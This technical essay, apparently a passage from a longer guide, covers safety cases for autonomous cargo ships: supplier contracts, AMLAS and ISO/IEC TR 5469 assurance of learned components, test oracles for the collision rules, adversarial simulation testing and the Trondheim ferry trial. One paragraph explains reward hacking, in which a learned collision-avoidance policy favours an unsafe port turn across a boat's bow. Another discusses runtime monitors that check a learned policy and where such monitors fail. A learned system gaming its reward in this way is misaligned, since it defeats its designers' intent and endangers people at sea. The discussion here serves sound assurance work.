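Defenders of contracts can reply that a single large argument has the same gaps and makes them harder to see. The late position example supports this, since the mismatch was easy to see in two written lines. The deleted boat example supports it less, because the missing requirement would have been no easier to see in a table than in a diagram. Little evidence compares the two approaches. McGeorge and Glomsrud say that, in their experience, starting from separate modules gives simpler cases than writing one large case and cutting it up, but they do not measure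 the difference.

Contracts also have to allow for guarantees that hold only most of the time. Suppose that, when their assumptions hold, the lookout meets its guarantee on 99% of approaches, the collision avoidance system on 99.5% and motion control on 99.9%. The ship can then guarantee its 500 metres on only about 98.4% of approaches. McGeorge and Glomsrud recommend doing this calculation in a model of the system and using the result in the safety case. An average can also hide higher failure rates in some conditions, so the author should check whether failures cluster in conditions such as rough water at night.

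### When suppliers keep their designs secret

Contracts let the lookout supplier withhold its design from the other companies, who need only its guarantee and assumptions. The Administration also needs reasons to believe the guarantee. For a learned lookout, these lie largely in the training and test data, which a supplier may regard as its most valuable secret. The supplier could show its module only to the Administration or a classification society, under a confidentiality agreement, but the Submitter would then be vouching for the ship without having read the lookout argument.

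Testers can also examine a product from outside. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a simulation that steers two other ships along different routes, searching for routes that make the ship under test collide. The experiment used a simplified collision avoidance system that could not consider several threatening ships at once and dealt with them in order of priority. The researchers knew about this weakness beforehand, so the experiment is a limited test of whether the search would find an unknown one.

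A supplier of such a system should list "no more than one ship on a collision course at a time" among its assumptions. The cargo ship's envelope allows up to six vessels within 3 nautical miles, so the refinement would fail before anyone ran a simulation. If the supplier left the assumption out, outside testing might be the owner's best chance of finding it.

A reviewer who can't see inside a module may want to rely on its integrity level under a standard such as IEC 61508. McGeorge and Glomsrud advise against letting such levels decide how rigorous the assurance has to be. They argue that technology now changes too fast for past experience to justify the levels, and prefer to judge the strength and objectivity of each argument directly. This is sensible for learned components, but the reviewer has to be able to read the argument. The owner should therefore write the reviewers' right of access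 into the purchase agreement, because a supplier has much less reason to open its files once the ship is in service.

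## Arguing that the learned parts are good enough

A reviewer who gains access to the lookout supplier's module needs to find a reason in it to believe that a neural network will detect the motor boat. Researchers at the University of York have developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for making this argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the first published version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) refines the method and works through an example, a camera system that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

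The six stages of AMLAS run alongside the development of the learned component. As in SACE, each stage ends with a GSN pattern to fill in, and developers return to earlier stages when a later one fails. The table applies the method to a hypothetical camera-based vessel detector on the cargo ship.

| Stage | Main claim in the pattern | What the author refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The detector meets its share of the ship's safety requirements in the defined environment | Descriptions of the ship, its waters and the detector; the list of requirements |
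| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the network are a valid translation of the ship's | Expert reviews; simulations |
| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the network | Justification of the data requirements; records of how the team collected and checked the data |
| 4. Learning | The way the developers built the network is sufficient | Development log; internal test results |
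| 5. Verification | The network meets each requirement on images the developers never saw | Independent test results; mathematical proofs where possible |
| 6. Deployment | The detector still meets its requirements on the ship, and will continue to | Log of deployment assumptions; hardware checks; integration tests |

### How far away the detector has to see the boat

In stage 1, the author writes requirements for the detector without mentioning machine learning. The limits used so far assume the ship turns as late as it can while still passing 500 metres from the boat, so it must begin the turn by a range of 1.2 nautical miles. But Rule 16 requires early action, so the designers would want the ship to turn sooner. In a hypothetical case, the ship should begin its turn 6 minutes before closest approach and needs 1 minute before that to detect the boat and plan the turn.

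```
Closing speed:    √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 knots
Warning needed:   6 + 1 = 7 minutes
Detection range:  14.1 × 7/60 ≈ 1.65 nautical miles
```

The turn then begins at about 1.41 nautical miles, and a 30-degree turn that takes a minute leaves about 620 metres between the vessels. If the cameras and tracker use 38 seconds of the minute before the turn, the boat enters the world model at 1.5 nautical miles, as the situational awareness contract guarantees. The planner has the other 22 seconds, plus about 55 in reserve before the 1.2-mile limit.

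The new range affects the operational envelope, which allows visibility as low as 5 nautical miles. In that visibility, the human eye can see a white light that only just complies with the COLREGs from about 1.56 nautical miles away. The author would have to raise the minimum visibility to about 6 nautical miles, unless trials show that the cameras do better than the eye.

The range also depends on the boat's speed. A boat crossing at 20 knots closes at about 22 knots, so seven minutes' warning requires detection at 2.6 nautical miles, but its white light only has to be visible at 2. Slowing the ship to 5 knots helps even less than it does with the 10-knot boat. The author would have to justify a later turn for fast boats or exclude waters where they are common at night.

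Small craft need separate requirements because they are hard to detect for different reasons:

| Craft | Difficulty | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Lit boat under 12 m | Its light looks like a shore light | The cameras detect it by 1.65 nautical miles on 99% of approaches |
| Unlit boat or kayak | An ordinary camera sees almost nothing at night | A thermal camera and radar together detect it by 1.65 nautical miles. Where they can't, the ship slows to 5 knots, which reduces the range needed to 1.3 |
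| Boat partly hidden by waves or another vessel | It is visible in only some images | The cameras detect it by 1.65 nautical miles with half the hull hidden, and the tracker keeps it in the world model until the ship would have passed it |

An unlit rowing boat isn't necessarily breaking the rules, because Rule 25 allows its crew to rely on a torch, provided they show it in time to prevent a collision.

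The 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues allows a lighter requirement on the learned component if conventional equipment or a person shares the work. Radar should meet the distance requirement here. A camera 20 metres above the water can estimate distance from the small downward angle to the boat, but at 1.65 nautical miles, a tenth of a degree of uncorrected pitch would shift that estimate by more than 600 metres. A camera can measure bearing much more easily than distance, and bearing is the main sign of collision risk under Rule 7.

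### From miles to pixels

In stage 2, the author translates these requirements into terms that developers can train and test for. By day, distance is expressed as size in an image. The motor boat might appear about 6 metres wide from the ship. At 1.65 nautical miles, it would cover fewer than four pixels across in an image 1,920 pixels wide, taken by a camera with a 60-degree view. With a 10-degree view it would cover about 22, but the ship would need six such cameras to watch the same arc. At night the boat is a point of light, and the network has to distinguish it from other lights by its movement or surroundings.

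The stop-sign detector has to find a sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it, but a score per frame can mislead. Suppose the ship's tracker accepts a boat once the network has found it in 8 out of 10 frames. If the network finds boats in 95% of frames and its misses are random, the tracker accepts the boat on 98.8% of approaches. If the network always finds 95% of boats and never finds the other 5%, which might all be kayaks, the tracker accepts the boat on only 95% of approaches and the kayaks never enter the world model. Both networks have the same score per frame, so the author should score them per approach instead.

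Paterson and colleagues set a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. A single average over all vessels could also hide the missed kayaks, so the vessel detector needs a threshold for each type of craft.

The network also has to meet its requirements in varied conditions. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues list levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which make 1,728 combinations. The vessel detector would need other conditions, such as wave height, spray on the lens and shore lights behind the boat. To check that the ship's safety requirements have been translated correctly into requirements for the detector, experts can review the translation, or developers can simulate a ship whose detector only just meets its requirements and see whether the ship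 still keeps its distance from other vessels.

### Data in place of a specification

Since nobody writes down rules for recognising a boat, the data serve much of the purpose of a specification. Stage 3 sets requirements for four properties of the data.

| Property | Stop-sign example | Vessel detector |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the data resemble what the system will encounter | The team removes German signs that UK roads don't have | Images come from similar cameras at a similar height, on similar coasts |
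| Accuracy: the labels are right | Each box covers the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Each box covers the whole boat, and a recorded GPS track confirms which distant light it was |
| Balance: there are enough examples of each kind | The team merges rare wildlife signs into one class and uses fewer speed signs | Kayaks and dinghies are well represented, even if most footage shows ferries |
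| Completeness: the data cover the conditions | Synthetic images make up a shortage of heavy rain | Staged night approaches fill gaps, with synthetic spray and rain where necessary |

Merging rare classes is riskier at sea. A network can do well on "small craft" as a group and still miss kayaks, so testers should report results for each type of craft even if the developers merged them for training. Developers who use synthetic rain also need evidence that it affects the network as real rain does.

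The team divides the data into a development set, an internal test set and a verification set that the developers never see. It should keep all the images from one approach in the same set. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so splitting them between the development and verification sets would mean the test partly measured memorization.

### Choosing, verifying and installing a network

In stage 4, the developers record each design choice and the reason for it. They usually train many candidate networks and choose among those that pass the internal tests. For the ship, missing a boat can kill people, but false detections also need a limit because they can cause needless turns. The stop-sign limit of under 1% of frames would still allow almost 36 false detections an hour at one frame a second. The tracker can discard random ones, but not a shore light that the network mistakes for a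 boat in every frame.

In stage 5, an independent team tests the chosen network and deliberately includes difficult images, such as a half-hidden boat in mist and poor light. This helps find weaknesses, but the score on such a set does not estimate how often the detector will succeed at sea. The 99% claim also needs a representative sample, such as the 299 night approaches without a miss.

Mathematical proof can supplement tests. Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that can prove a network's answer for a particular image stays the same in any fog below a certain level. In their illustration, the detector fails its requirement above a fog level of 0.5 on the tool's scale. Anyone using this result for a ship would have to show what 0.5 means in nautical miles of visibility. The proof covers only the images in the verification set. In 2025, such methods could not handle many of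 the large networks in industrial use.

In Stage 6, the team has to repeat the verification tests on the ship's onboard computer, because it may need a compressed version of the network that stores its numbers less precisely. The tests should also measure speed under load. On the cargo ship, they would need to include a brightly lit harbour, where images could wait in a queue for 30 seconds.

The author also has to argue that someone or something will notice when the detector stops working well. The 2021 guidance has separate claims that the system monitors for erroneous behaviour and that it responds acceptably. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) covers one kind of monitor, which flags inputs unlike the training data. Such a monitor might flag an unfamiliar type of vessel, but probably not an unlit kayak on a dark night, because that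 image looks like ordinary empty sea.

Monitoring also has to cover hazards that nobody foresaw. When a hospital system for diagnosing prostate cancer came into use, its developers found a new kind of error in which the diagnosis was correct but the marked area of tissue was too small. A vessel detector could make a similar error by recognising a tug but not the barge it was towing. The ship might then steer between them, into the tow line, even though detecting the tug would count as a success in testing.

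### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and a maritime example

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), classifies AI by how hard it is to assure, which AMLAS does not do. It extends the methods of IEC 61508 to AI, but as a technical report it gives guidance and sets no requirements. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) applies TR 5469 to a hypothetical autonomous vessel.

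The scheme combines two scales. The usage level describes the role of the AI:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the cargo ship |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety function, and can make decisions automatically | The detector feeds a system that turns the ship |
| A2 | Part of a safety function, but cannot make decisions automatically | The detector alerts an officer, who chooses the turn |
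| B1, B2 | Used in developing a safety-related system | AI helps engineers write test scenarios |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect the system indirectly | AI recommends a speed to save fuel |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | AI drafts cargo paperwork |

The technology class describes whether engineers know how to assure it:

- **Class 1:** Existing safety standards are enough, as for a fixed set of hand-written rules.
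- **Class 2:** Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap.
- **Class 3:** Nobody can identify enough methods to make the risk acceptable. An example is a controller that continues to learn and change at sea.

Barker and colleagues consider a system that uses a neural network to identify objects in camera images. They put it at level A1 because the vessel is fully autonomous, and in class 2 because the network does not learn at sea and because other sensors, such as radar, back up the cameras.

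The cargo ship's detector would also be at level A1, since the planner's 22 seconds leave no time to wait for an operator's approval. Its class is less certain because radar may barely register a small fibreglass boat, which would leave no backup for the craft the cameras are most likely to miss. The author would need radar trials with small craft before relying on the class 2 label.

For level A1 and class 2, Barker and colleagues give acceptance criteria for one property, "specifiability", which concerns how well developers can specify what the network should do:

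- **Amount of data:** The data cover the intended conditions.
- **Type of data:** The team specifies object classes and their definitions, weather, geographic areas and backgrounds.
- **Labels:** Labellers follow written guidelines, and independent reviewers check random samples.
- **Labellers:** The team sets a minimum number of independent labellers and checks that they agree.

These checks are sensible and largely overlap with stage 3 of AMLAS. But Barker and colleagues give no figures for the amount of data or the number of labellers, so whoever writes a safety case has to justify both.

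### Does AMLAS go far enough?

Barker and colleagues describe AMLAS as "not yet tailored to the highest levels of assurance" that autonomous vessels need. They also object that it focuses on failures specific to machine learning and neglects wider risks over a system's life.

The York researchers say that AMLAS covers only the learned component. Hawkins and colleagues warn against using it in isolation and take the acceptable level of risk from the wider safety process. Paterson and colleagues recommend combining it with SACE or with industry-specific standards. This answers the second objection well, since a safety case that uses both AMLAS and SACE covers the wider system. It only partly answers the first. A stricter risk target leads to stricter thresholds in stage 2, but the patterns do not specify when a case needs more independent checks or additional kinds of evidence.

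Integrity levels are meant to do that, but they may not suit machine learning. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that the strictest level allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, whereas learned classifiers typically made between one error in 10 and one in 1,000. Paterson and colleagues themselves list unsolved problems, including how to set precise metrics and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds.

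More detailed rules may come from ISO and IEC, which are drafting a specification on the same subject as TR 5469. In May 2024 they registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which will contain requirements. Comments on a committee draft of *Part 3*, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

### When the learned part chooses the manoeuvre

A tester can check the detector's output against whether a boat was there. A learned collision avoidance system is harder to check, because a single rudder order is rarely right or wrong by itself. A ten-degree turn might be the start of a good manoeuvre or the first of many small turns that confuse the other boat's skipper.

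AMLAS focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train on labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it to reinforcement learning. The six stages remain, with four main changes:

- **Requirements** apply to whole sequences of actions. If the software has full control, they are largely the same as the requirements for the vehicle.
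- **Plans replace the data sets.** A simulator generates the experience as the software learns, so the team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it.
- **The reward function**, which scores the software's behaviour during training, goes into the development log.
- **Failure records** cover the sequence of events that led to a failure.

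The reward function matters because software can earn a high score by behaving in a way nobody wanted, which is known as reward hacking. In the night crossing, for example, if the boat keeps its course and speed, the ship would pass it at the same distance after a 30-degree turn to port or to starboard. The turn to port takes the ship across the boat's bow, which it should avoid under Rule 15. With shallow water to starboard, a reward based only on distance and depth would favour the turn to port. The developers would have to penalise crossing ahead, and the verification team would have to test for it separately, since the problem would not show up in the total reward.

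Imrie and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones. The vehicle passed the developers' 1,000 trials. The verification team then ran 500 random trials and 250 that started close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Random trials | Trials starting near the obstacle |
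|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The difficult trials revealed two failures that the random ones had missed, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3. For the cargo ship, similar trials might start with the boat already at 1.2 nautical miles or with a second boat on the other side.

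But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The drop from 60.8% to 57.6% could easily be due to chance, and a score of 60.8% in 500 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 57%. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the test results are averages, so individual missions may have broken the limit even in the random trials.

The verification team also used software to check a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. Two of the printed formulas swap the codes for hitting the obstacle and reaching the goal, so the first requires a collision on at least 60% of missions. This is probably only an error in the write-up, because the reported results fit the intended meaning. In a real safety case, the same error could produce a valid proof of the wrong property. The AMLAS verification pattern therefore requires a justification that the formal properties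 represent the original requirement.

Work on assuring reinforcement learning is at an early stage. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues wrote a safety case in 2024 for a learned controller on a small test car, but according to Imrie and colleagues, the case covered only three AMLAS stages and was written after the controller was built. Clinicians and engineers have also used AMLAS for software that recommends sepsis treatment. Imrie and colleagues plan to move from simulation to a physical robot. The same move will be harder for a ship, because waves, wind and other people's decisions are difficult to simulate accurately.

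### A simpler monitor beside the learned policy

It is much easier to argue that a learned policy is safe enough if simpler software checks its decisions. Barker and colleagues recommend such checks for class 3 technology, along with a fallback and a ban on learning at sea. The contents of ISO/IEC TR 5469 include a similar idea, a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits. Imrie and colleagues suggest post-shielding, in which software replaces an unsafe action with one known to be safe.

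For the night crossing, a monitor could apply these rules:

```
Accept the planned manoeuvre only if:
  - it is one turn to starboard of at least 30°
  - it begins before the boat is 1.2 nautical miles away
  - the ship passes behind the boat, at least 500 m from it
  - the water is at least 10 m deep along the whole manoeuvre
Otherwise, use the hand-written planner until the boat is past and clear.
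```

Engineers can assure the monitor's rules in the usual way, and judging a manoeuvre is easier than finding a good one. The main argument can then rest on the monitor and the hand-written planner, while evidence about the policy's training mostly bears on how often the monitor has to intervene. If the monitor rejects a turn planned for 1.41 nautical miles, the hand-written planner has up to 55 seconds to begin its own turn.

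The final rule keeps the ship from switching back and forth between the two planners. If the learned policy took over again as soon as its plan looked acceptable, the ship might make a series of small course changes, contrary to Rule 8.

The monitor uses the same world model as the policy, so if the boat is missing from that model, holding course passes every check. Extra guards, like those in the monitor template by Bloomfield and colleagues, could detect heavy rain or a failed camera but probably not a single missed kayak. Encounters with several vessels are also difficult because a turn that is correct for one vessel may bring the ship too close to another, and simple rules might reject every available manoeuvre.

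If the hand-written planner has to be good enough to take over at any moment, the owner may ask why the ship needs a learned policy. The policy might take shorter routes or handle busy waters more smoothly, but the builder would have to demonstrate that benefit. On a quiet coastal route, the cargo ship could use the hand-written planner alone, and the builder would have one fewer learned component to defend in the safety case.

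## Producing the evidence in simulation and at sea

Even if the cargo ship uses only a hand-written planner, the builder has to show that the ship keeps clear of the motor boat with imperfect sensors and in bad weather. Most of the tests will be simulated, because staging thousands of near-collisions at sea would be slow, expensive and dangerous. Nobody can watch 100,000 simulated crossings, so software has to judge them as well as run them.

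### Scoring a manoeuvre

Testers call the person or program that decides whether a run passes the test oracle. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, explain why the COLREGs make this job hard: the drafters kept the wording flexible on purpose so that it would fit many situations. For the night crossing, an oracle might use these measures, with illustrative pass marks:

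| Wording in the rules | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| "Early" action (Rule 16) | Time left before the collision when the turn begins | At least 6 minutes |
| "Readily apparent" (Rule 8) | Size of the turn | At least 30° |
| No series of small alterations (Rule 8) | Number of course changes before the boat is past and clear | One |
| "Safe distance" (Rule 8) | Closest distance | At least 500 m |
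| Avoid crossing ahead (Rule 15) | Side on which the ship passes | Behind the boat |

The author also has to choose how to combine the measures. Suppose the ship turns 35 degrees, starting five and a half minutes before it would have hit the boat, and passes about 650 metres away. It beats the pass mark for distance by 30% and for size of turn by 17%, but misses the pass mark for time by 8%. If the author averages the three margins, the score is +13% and the ship passes. Temporal logic, the notation Pedersen and colleagues used to write eight COLREG rules, normally takes the worst margin when several conditions must all hold, so the score is −8% and the ship fails.

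The worst margin is better for a safety case, because a wide berth does not make up for leaving the boat's skipper in doubt. Points and penalties, which Woerner proposed in 2016 for encounters with a single ship, are more useful for comparing two versions of the software.

### When the rules conflict

The table works for one boat in open water. With a second vessel or a narrow channel, the ship may have conflicting duties, which the COLREGs do not fully rank. Courts have settled some of these conflicts after collisions. *Ever Smart v Alexandra 1* (2021) involved a container ship leaving a narrow channel and a tanker waiting to enter it. The lower courts had held that the crossing rules did not apply because of the channel. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Rule 15 continues to apply until the approaching vessel is on its final approach and is shaping its course to enter on the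 correct side.

Verma, Varghese and colleagues, in *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, turn such rulings into an ordered list of questions for a ship's software:

1. Is there immediate danger? If so, Rule 2(b) allows a departure from the other rules.
2. Does either vessel have a special status under Rule 18, such as fishing?
3. Is visibility poor enough for Rule 19 to apply?
4. Is the ship in a narrow channel (Rule 9) or a traffic lane?
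5. Is it overtaking, meeting head-on or crossing (Rules 13 to 17)?

Further steps resolve any remaining conflict, check that the manoeuvre is safe, give the sound signals and record which rule overrode which. A test oracle could use this record to explain why a run failed.

In one of their worked encounters, the ship has to give way to a tanker crossing from starboard, but there is shallow water to starboard and a fishing vessel to port. In another, it is overtaking in a narrow channel when a vessel that is not yet on its final approach crosses from starboard. In both, the ship should slow down substantially, with a slight turn to starboard in the first. A scorer that required a single 30-degree turn would fail both manoeuvres. The cargo ship also needs an exception to that requirement when the motor boat comes out from a shallow coast.

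The ranking needs correcting before anyone tests a ship against it. Verma and colleagues put Rule 18 above Rule 9, but Rule 18 begins "Except where Rules 9, 10 and 13 otherwise require". In their third encounter, a ship constrained by its draught is in a narrow channel, and a ferry is crossing from starboard on a steady bearing. They conclude that the ship should hold its course and speed. The ferry should not have got in its way, but under Rule 8(f) a vessel that others must not impede must still fully comply with the steering rules once there is a risk of collision. A test oracle built on their answer would score the ship well for continuing towards the ferry.

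One line of the printed code also has a variable where the ship's name belongs, so a program would treat the ferry, too, as constrained by its draught. An advantage of written rules is that a maritime lawyer can find such mistakes by reading them. Verma and colleagues assume perfect sensor data and leave restricted visibility for later work.

The *Ever Smart* ruling adds another measure, whether a vessel is on its "final approach". The court gave no numbers, so someone has to define the term by position, heading and speed before a program can apply it.

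### Choosing the encounters

Researchers often use a standard set of encounters to test collision-avoidance planners. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* tests its planner on the Imazu problems, 22 encounters with one to three other ships. Using the same encounters makes planners easy to compare, but 22 are far too few to represent a coastal route.

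Testing every combination isn't possible either. Two boats have 100 million possible encounters if north–south position, east–west position, course and speed each take ten levels per boat, not counting variations in weather or sensor errors.

Recorded traffic shows which encounters are common, but most recordings come from the automatic identification system (AIS), the radio transponder that larger ships must carry. Motor boats under 12 metres usually don't have to carry one, so a test set drawn from AIS data could leave out the craft the cargo ship is most likely to miss. The builder would also need radar or camera surveys of the route.

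Vasanthan and colleagues describe the remaining problem as a long tail. Some situations will arise within months of operation, and testing has to find them before the ship enters service. Others might arise once in a century, and at some point along the tail someone has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### How much sensor error the planner can tolerate

The simulations in the cargo ship's case so far assume a perfect world model. At the 2025 European safety and reliability conference (ESREL), Løvoll and colleagues presented a method for removing that assumption. At each step, their closed-loop simulator takes the true position of the other ship, adds an error, and passes the result through a tracker to the collision avoidance system. The ship then moves, and the new true positions feed the next step.

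The simulations covered a head-on meeting and a crossing in calm, open water, with the other ship holding a straight course. The error was random noise in the other ship's position. Its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, was increased in steps, and each encounter was run 1,000 times at each step. The closest distance between the ships measured safety, and the number of course changes above 10 degrees was a rough measure of COLREG compliance.

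| Result | Head-on | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Average closest distance, no noise | 374 m | 358 m |
| Average closest distance with noise | About 365 m above 15 m of noise | About 330 m from 8 m of noise |
| Noise at which the distance visibly shrinks | About 5 m | Even low levels |
| Average number of course changes, no noise | About 3 | About 7 |

Noise also caused more course changes and more variable results, and both effects were larger in the crossing than in the head-on meeting. A limit on sensor error that is good enough for one kind of encounter may therefore be too loose for another.

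To turn such results into a requirement, the safety case's author fixes the distance the ship must keep, finds the largest error at which the ship still keeps it, and makes that error the limit in the lookout's contract. If the ship had to keep an average distance of at least 340 metres in the crossing, the noise would have to stay below 8 metres. Løvoll and colleagues demonstrate the method but do not set a limit.

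Eight metres is demanding, because at 1.65 nautical miles, the range at which the cargo ship has to detect the boat, a bearing error of 1 degree moves the boat's apparent position by 53 metres. IMO's performance standard for ship radar allows a bearing error of that size. Tracking smooths out much of the noise, but heavy smoothing also makes the tracker slower to detect that the boat has turned.

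Before using the method, the cargo ship's builder would need to change the pass mark so that it limits how many runs come too close, not the average distance. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs come within 500 metres, the builder could allow at most four runs that close in 1,000. The builder would also need a planner that performs well enough with perfect data. The one in the study made about seven significant course changes in a crossing without noise, which Løvoll and colleagues attribute to a probable weakness in the algorithm, and its passing distance of 358 metres would already fail the cargo ship's limit.

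The choice of errors matters as much. The simulator can add a constant bias as well as random noise, but the published results cover only the noise, which the team did not base on measurements from real sensors. For the motor boat, the dangerous errors are a missing detection, a position that is 30 seconds old, and a tracker that loses the boat behind a wave. Each needs its own series of runs. Løvoll and colleagues plan to add typical sensor failures, a planner that avoids grounding, and other ships that break the rules.

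### Searching for failures

Most random runs test encounters the ship handles easily. An automated search instead uses the score from each run to choose the next one. Vasanthan and colleagues describe a 2020 framework for ships in which a program sets up an encounter, a simulator runs it, an oracle scores it, and a search method picks new encounters close to those the ship handled badly.

Torben and colleagues published a more formal version in 2022, *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested encounter from the scores of similar ones and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. For example, if the ship passed 560 metres from a boat travelling at 10 knots and 510 metres from one at 14 knots, the model might predict 490 metres at 16 knots, give or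 take 40, and the search would simulate that speed next. The search stops when it finds a violation or when the model predicts with enough confidence that every encounter in the range would pass the test. They tried the method on the collision avoidance system of a small, fast vessel and found violations that they thought manual or brute-force testing would have struggled to reveal.

This can support a stronger claim than a list of passed tests, because it also covers encounters between those simulated. But the model assumes that similar encounters have similar scores. A planner that turns to starboard for a boat at 15 knots and to port for one at 15.1 breaks that assumption, and the search could miss a narrow band of failures. The author should check for such jumps, perhaps with extra random runs, before relying on the stated confidence.

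In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the ship's surroundings, including other vessels, and scores higher the closer it comes to causing an accident by plausible means. Aerospace researchers introduced the method in 2015 for aircraft collision avoidance, and Hjelmeland and colleagues used it in 2022 to look for failure modes in an autonomous ferry.

The latest version for ships appeared in November 2026, in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. Two other ships start from one of 100 traffic situations. A program can change each ship's route at up to five points, by no more than 30 degrees each time, and it loses points for abrupt changes. After training, the program caused a collision in 68 of the 100 situations, and the average over five separate training runs was 66.8.

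That figure is not an accident rate, because the other ships were trying to cause a collision and the system under test had a known weakness with several threats at once. A tester also has to judge, for each collision, whether a competent skipper could plausibly have steered as the other ships did. The 32 remaining situations don't show that the ship under test was safe in them, since in some the other ships were too slow or too far away to reach it.

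The most useful result for a safety case came when the researchers changed the system under test to turn to port instead of starboard. The number of collisions caused by the same search fell from 68 to 19. A builder who saw that drop after a software update might think the update had made the ship much safer, but the search was out of date. After further training on both versions of the system, it made the changed system collide 55 times. A builder therefore has to retrain the search after each significant update, and the original training took about five days on 64 processor cores.

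The researchers counted collisions in the same 100 situations they had used for training, so the results do not show how well the search would work in new ones. They also compared three learning algorithms with one another but not with random routes, so the study does not show how much the learning adds.

*Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) extends the idea by searching over the vessel's own waypoints, and *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) does so by training a learned planner on encounters in which it breaks the rules. Such training is a sensible way to improve a planner, but the planner then needs to be verified on different encounters.

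### The simulator needs its own argument

Every simulated result depends on the claim that the simulator behaves like the real ship and its surroundings. The assurance case should treat that claim as a goal with its own evidence, not as an assumption.

For the cargo ship, geometry shows how accurate the simulator has to be. The latest permitted turn clears the 500-metre limit by only about 20 metres, and that margin has gone if the turn takes 80 seconds instead of 60. The simulator therefore has to predict the closest distance to within 20 metres, and turn time is only one source of error. Part of the argument might look like this:

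```
G10 Goal: in crossings inside {operational envelope}, the simulator
          predicts the closest distance to within 20 m
   C10 Context: {simulator version}, {ship loading}, {sea states}
   S10 Strategy: argument over each model and the whole simulator
      G11 Goal: simulated turn times are within 10 s of measured ones
         Sn11 Solution: turning trial report
      G12 Goal: simulated errors in the world model match those
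                recorded at sea
         UNDEVELOPED
      G13 Goal: simulated boats move as real ones do
         UNDEVELOPED
      G14 Goal: simulations of staged sea encounters reproduce the
                measured closest distances to within 20 m
         UNDEVELOPED
```

An error of 10 seconds in turn time uses up about 9 of the 20 metres. G14 is needed because models that are accurate separately can still give a wrong result when combined. Glomsrud and colleagues recommend testing each simulation model by itself, as a black box, to check that it behaves as expected when connected to the rest. This testing matters even for parts that are not under test, because a simulated lookout that is better than the real one would make the planner look safer than it is.

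A simulator is valid only for particular questions. The one Løvoll and colleagues used can support claims about sensor noise but not about grounding, because it does not model the seabed. Turning trials in a flat calm would not support G11 in 1.25-metre waves, the top of the envelope, and trials with an empty ship would not support it for a fully loaded one.

In co-simulation, suppliers deliver compiled models that hide their workings, and the models exchange values at set times. This lets a tester combine models from rival companies, but the owner has to trust each supplier's account of how well its model matches its product. The interval between exchanges also adds a delay that the real ship may not have.

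Model ships offer a step between simulation and sea trials. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes such a facility at NTNU. Its real water and hardware produce effects that simulations leave out, without risk to anyone. However, a 1:50 model moves through a manoeuvre about seven times faster than the ship, so the 75 seconds the planner has to choose a turn become about 11, but the computer needs just as long to do the calculation. Testers have to allow for this, or delays will appear worse in the basin than they are at sea.

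### The Trondheim ferry trial

Full-scale trials do not depend on the accuracy of a simulation model. The best-known public one is the trial of *milliAmpere2* in Trondheim in September and October 2022. *Lessons learned from the trial operation of an autonomous urban passenger ferry* (Alsos, Saghafian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ferry made almost 500 trips over a 100-metre crossing in three weeks and carried more than 1,500 passengers. *Autoremote operation of urban passenger ferries* (Smogeli, 2023), a presentation by the company whose software steered the ferry, gives 400 crossings.

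*User Experience of Autonomous Ferries* (Petermann, Alsos and colleagues, 2026) reports that a safety operator stayed on board throughout the rides but did not interact with passengers, so that the trip would feel fully autonomous. In 164 interviews after the rides, passengers described them as calm and quiet, but some thought the ferry was malfunctioning when it paused for other traffic or drifted as it corrected for the current.

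Eide, Breivik and colleagues designed the trial in *The autonomous urban passenger ferry milliAmpere2* mainly to study how passengers and operators perceived trust and safety, but also used it to bring together work on navigation, batteries, remote monitoring and risk assessment. The trial is good evidence that a small autonomous ferry can run a public service in a busy canal under supervision. The published summaries don't give the number of interventions, the figure a safety case would need most. Without it, the 500 trips show how the ferry and its operator performed together, but little about what the ferry would have done alone.

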